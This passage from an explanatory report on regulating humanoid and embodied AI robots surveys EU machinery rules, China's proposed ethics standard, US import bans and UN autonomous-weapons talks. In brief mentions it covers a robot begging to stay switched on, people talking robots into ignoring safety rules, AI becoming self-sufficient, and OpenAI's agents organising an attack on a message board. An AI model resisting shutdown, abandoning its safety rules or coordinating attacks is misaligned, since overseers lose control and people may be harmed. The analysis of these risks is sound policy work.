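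Another option is to forbid embodied AI wherever people could not practically appeal to a human decision-maker. If this applied to every decision, it would ban all humanoids, because nobody can intervene in each adjustment to a robot's balance. To avoid that, lawmakers would have to list the decisions that need a person, such as whether to restrain a patient.

The remaining recommendations are more safety research, industry standards that companies can update faster than international ones, and preparation for the economic and social effects. Perlo and colleagues want governments to draft plans to support people who lose their jobs to robots, and suggest taxes to prevent a few owners from gaining too much power. Such support would replace a power-station worker's wages but not his ability to strike, so it would not preserve AI's dependence on human labour.

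### Gaps in existing law

Perlo and colleagues reviewed American, British and EU law in 2025. They found that it covered physical harm and privacy best, though incompletely, and barely addressed job losses, the concentration of power, or people's attachment to machines. Nobody had settled who should certify a robot that moves between homes, shops and schools. Product-safety laboratories that now test materials and locking mechanisms could not be expected to judge how a robot reasons.

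They also find the rules on monitoring robots after sale unclear, and call two EU requirements contradictory. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to keep data about safety-related decisions for a year, while the AI Act requires records from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months. A company could comply with both laws by keeping both sets of records for a year. The more serious problem is that regulators have not said who should monitor robots once they are in use.

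Perlo and colleagues ask whether an embodied AI system should be allowed to build others, which bears directly on whether AI could become self-sufficient, but they do not propose an answer. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* raises the related question of whether people could more reliably keep AI systems dependent on them. It also warns that a system far short of a robot army might be catastrophic if it could assassinate world leaders or run a biology laboratory by itself. A government that tracked only the number of robots could therefore miss the most dangerous ones.

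### The law in late 2026

The EU's new Machinery Regulation will replace an older directive on 20 January 2027. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), changes to the timetable of the AI Act have not delayed it. Perlo and colleagues write that the regulation covers hazards such as unsafe materials and people getting trapped inside a machine, and sets requirements for emergency stops. It also mentions machines whose behaviour evolves on its own. It does not cover self-driving cars or aerial drones, which have their own rules.

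Two of its requirements concern human control. A machine must not act outside its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. The first requirement suits a robot that puts brackets on trays, but it is harder to apply to a household humanoid whose main attraction is that it can do almost anything. If the manufacturer defines the task as housework, the requirement barely limits the robot, but if the manufacturer lists specific chores, the robot may have to refuse any others. On the second requirement, Perlo and colleagues ask whether correcting a machine means overriding it as it moves, sending it a software update, or something else.

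Manufacturers often show that they meet such requirements by following technical standards. Le Fil Robotique described a guide that examined five ISO texts on the safety of humanoid and legged robots, none of which had been published yet.

The AI Act also forbids the software from using certain techniques to manipulate people's decisions and from collecting pictures of faces indiscriminately. Perlo and colleagues think the Act's protection of fundamental rights could cover unhealthy attachments to robots, but only if lawmakers said so explicitly.

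China's government has addressed attachment more directly. On 2 December 2026 its industry ministry said it would seek public comment on a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (Global Times, 2026) reports that the standard would bar robots from encouraging users to become emotionally dependent on them, and would require them to identify themselves as robots whenever switched on. Users would have to agree explicitly before any intimate physical contact, and could turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. Every robot would also need a unique, tamper-proof identifier.

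HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots* adds that the manufacturers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech helped draft the rules. Earlier in the year, China's science ministry said in guidelines that developers should not optimise for longer use or deeper attachment. Those guidelines may be harder to enforce than the one-touch switch, because an inspector can press a switch but would have to examine a company's training methods to learn what it had optimised for.

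Experiments with the robot Nao suggest that turning off a robot's displays of fear would probably help more than making it say that it is a robot. But a robot could beg to stay on without encouraging anyone to depend on it, so the standard would need to specifically mention such pleas. The switch for emotional displays also leaves the motors running, so an owner would still need a separate way to stop the robot's body.

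The main federal measure in the United States restricts humanoid robots by where they are made. The Federal Communications Commission bans imports of new foreign-made humanoids on national security grounds, as Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported on 28 July. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) describes China as the target. A few days earlier, Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had passed a bill to stop the military from using Chinese robots.

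These measures could reduce the risk of a foreign company or government taking control of robots in American homes through a software update. They do not make an American robot easier to stop. They are also costly for buyers, because Chinese companies make nearly all the humanoids shipped worldwide.

Massachusetts legislators have considered a bill that would ban the manufacture, sale and use of armed robots, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. The bill would also ban using any robot to threaten, harass or physically restrain someone. Federal defence work would be exempt, and the police could still use robots for bomb disposal and some emergencies. Victims could sue, so enforcement would not depend entirely on prosecutors.

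The ban on restraint might unintentionally make it illegal for care homes to use a robot to hold a confused patient still so that he doesn't fall out of bed, unless courts treated this as care or the state attorney general granted a waiver. The bill would not otherwise restrict peaceful robots, however autonomous they were.

Perlo and colleagues report that in Britain a drone must be able to return safely to the ground if it fails or loses its connection. A similar rule might suit humanoids better than any of the proposals above. It would require a humanoid to come to rest without hurting anyone, which engineers are still learning how to achieve.

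### Fourteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The closest attempt to require by treaty that humans decide when to use physical force is the UN-backed talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person's approval. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. On 21 November 2026, after a week-long conference in Geneva, the countries agreed to spend two more years working on a possible agreement.

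Countries agreed at UN talks to develop an international pact on autonomous weapons, but they did not agree that it would be binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will instead develop an "instrument" and recommend its legal form. A binding protocol remains possible. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference chose the word "develop" after some delegations objected to "negotiate". Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them.

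A majority was not enough because the convention works by consensus, which lets any one country block an agreement, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Brazil, Austria and five other countries had proposed starting negotiations, and in October 163 states had supported a call for them in a UN General Assembly committee. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had settled for talking about the issue "for the 14th year". Activists say that armed drones have already struck targets independently in a few conflicts.

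This record is discouraging for Butler's proposal. Machines that kill without anyone's approval are among the easiest to argue against, and his treaty would also ban driverless cars and household robots. Because it covers military vehicles and aircraft, the United States and Russia would have at least as much reason to object. Supporters of a ban could leave the convention and write their own treaty, as opponents of landmines did in 1997. But the United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and a ban on robots that left out the largest makers of robots and AI would have little effect.

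Talks on autonomous weapons offer a useful alternative to banning bodies. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. These rules would apply to what a drone attacks, so it could still balance itself in the wind. Lawmakers could similarly let civilian robots control their own movement and reserve certain decisions for people.

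A rule requiring a person to approve each drone attack is difficult to check, because the same drone can attack with or without approval and nobody watching from the ground could tell the difference. Inspectors would need reliable records of who approved each attack, and an army would be unlikely to want to share those during a war.

### The case against restriction

One objection to almost any strict rule is that it would delay the benefits that robots may bring to elderly care and dangerous work. Another is that it could be unnecessary if customers demanded safe robots. Perlo and colleagues compare this to Apple's use of privacy as a selling point, but they also expect competition to push companies to release robots too early. Customers can also only reward safety that affects them. A buyer may notice that a humanoid keeps falling over, but she has little reason to care whether it adds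 slightly to a robot workforce that could one day replace her country's power-station staff.

Competition between states is a more serious obstacle. According to Global Times, a Chinese official expected the country to produce more than 100,000 humanoid robots in 2026. A country that gave up robots on its own would lose their labour while its rivals kept it, and might also face its rivals' robot soldiers. Liu asks whether the race has to have a loser and whether countries can reach a global consensus on regulation. If they can't, the pressure not to fall behind will be strongest for military robots, which most threaten people's control over their rulers.

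Rivalry doesn't rule out all restrictions. The American import ban came in July. From 29 December 2026, China will require export licences for certain legged robots, joints and software, on the grounds that armies could use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal. These rules restrict who gets the robots but don't limit how many a country builds. The import ban may even increase production in the United States by protecting American companies from cheaper competitors.

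Deciding what counts as a body is also difficult. A ban on humanoids would miss driverless cars and robot arms, while a ban on every device that AI can move might cover lifts and automatic doors. A ban based on Paolo and colleagues' definition of embodiment would even cover a network router. *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* raises the harder case of automated cloud laboratories, whose equipment carries out experiments that customers order remotely. A software agent that owned no robot could still order an experiment that produced something dangerous. Lawmakers could deal with this better by checking what people and AI systems order than by deciding whether the laboratory was a body.

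Finally, governments might restrict robots while software escaped control. Perlo and colleagues consider the objection that most of the risks from robots come from the language models inside them, so making the models safe would make the robots safe. They agree that the risks overlap. Researchers have shown that people can talk some robots into ignoring their safety rules, as they can with chatbots. But Perlo and colleagues reply that safe software isn't enough, because a robot that behaved well in simulation may still fail in the physical world, and a malfunction during surgery could kill the patient.

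That reply justifies testing robots, but it doesn't show that robots should come first when a government has few inspectors. An inspector of robots would not have found the message board on which OpenAI's agents organised their attack. Perlo and colleagues also note that weak batteries, limited onboard computing and a restricted range of motion hold back robots but not software agents. These limits give designers and lawmakers more time to make robots safe, though they will have less time if AI systems start to help design better hardware.
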